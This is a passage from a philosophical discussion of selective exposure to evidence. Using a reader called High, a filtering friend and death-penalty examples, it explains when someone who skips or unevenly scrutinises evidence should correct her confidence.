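High's belief of 0.78 also allows for bad news in the unread part, because it is the average of the beliefs she might reach by reading on. Kelly calls for a correction because people know which way their evidence is skewed, but High doesn't expect her habit to move her belief in either direction on average. The solvers of Dorst's word puzzles, by contrast, can foresee which way their beliefs will drift.

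Leopold's case differs from High's because the friend decides what to pass on based on its content. Suppose a friend reads the costly part for High and mentions it only if it favors A. The free part favors A, and the friend says nothing. If High knows the friend does this, she can infer that the costly part favors B, and her belief should fall to 0.47. If she doesn't know, she will reasonably stay at 0.78.

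People can also do to themselves what the friend does to High. Someone may start an article, sense that it is turning against her view, and close it. Because she stopped in response to what the article says, her stopping is evidence against her view. If she stays at 0.78, she is too confident.

Kelly's correction also applies to people who take unchecked evidence at face value. In the earlier example, a supporter of the death penalty finds the contrary study flawed and leaves the favorable one unchecked. If she allows for the chance that the favorable study is flawed too, she ends at 0.81 and has nothing to correct. If she treats it as sound because she noticed no flaws, she ends at 0.90, and learning about her uneven scrutiny should bring her down to 0.81.

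Scrutiny is harder to allow for when it consists of looking for other explanations. Kelly describes two neighboring states, one of which has the death penalty and a lower murder rate. A supporter of the death penalty attributes the difference to it and stops there, while an opponent looks for another explanation and finds a plausible one. Both may be reasonable, because how far the figures support deterrence depends on which other explanations one is aware of. But unlike High, who can calculate the chance that the costly part favors B, the supporter can't calculate the chance of an explanation she has never thought of. She can only leave some probability for explanations she would have found if she had looked, and she should leave more if she knows she rarely looks when the evidence suits her.

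High would also go wrong if she forgot how she had selected her evidence. Suppose she remembers a year later that a report favored A, but not that she read only its free part. If she treats it as a complete report with both parts favoring A, she will be 93% sure of A, although A is true in only 78% of such cases. Compte's nurse makes the same error when she registers only strong evidence and then treats it as all the evidence. A rational reader who skips evidence therefore has to remember that she did, which also takes some effort.
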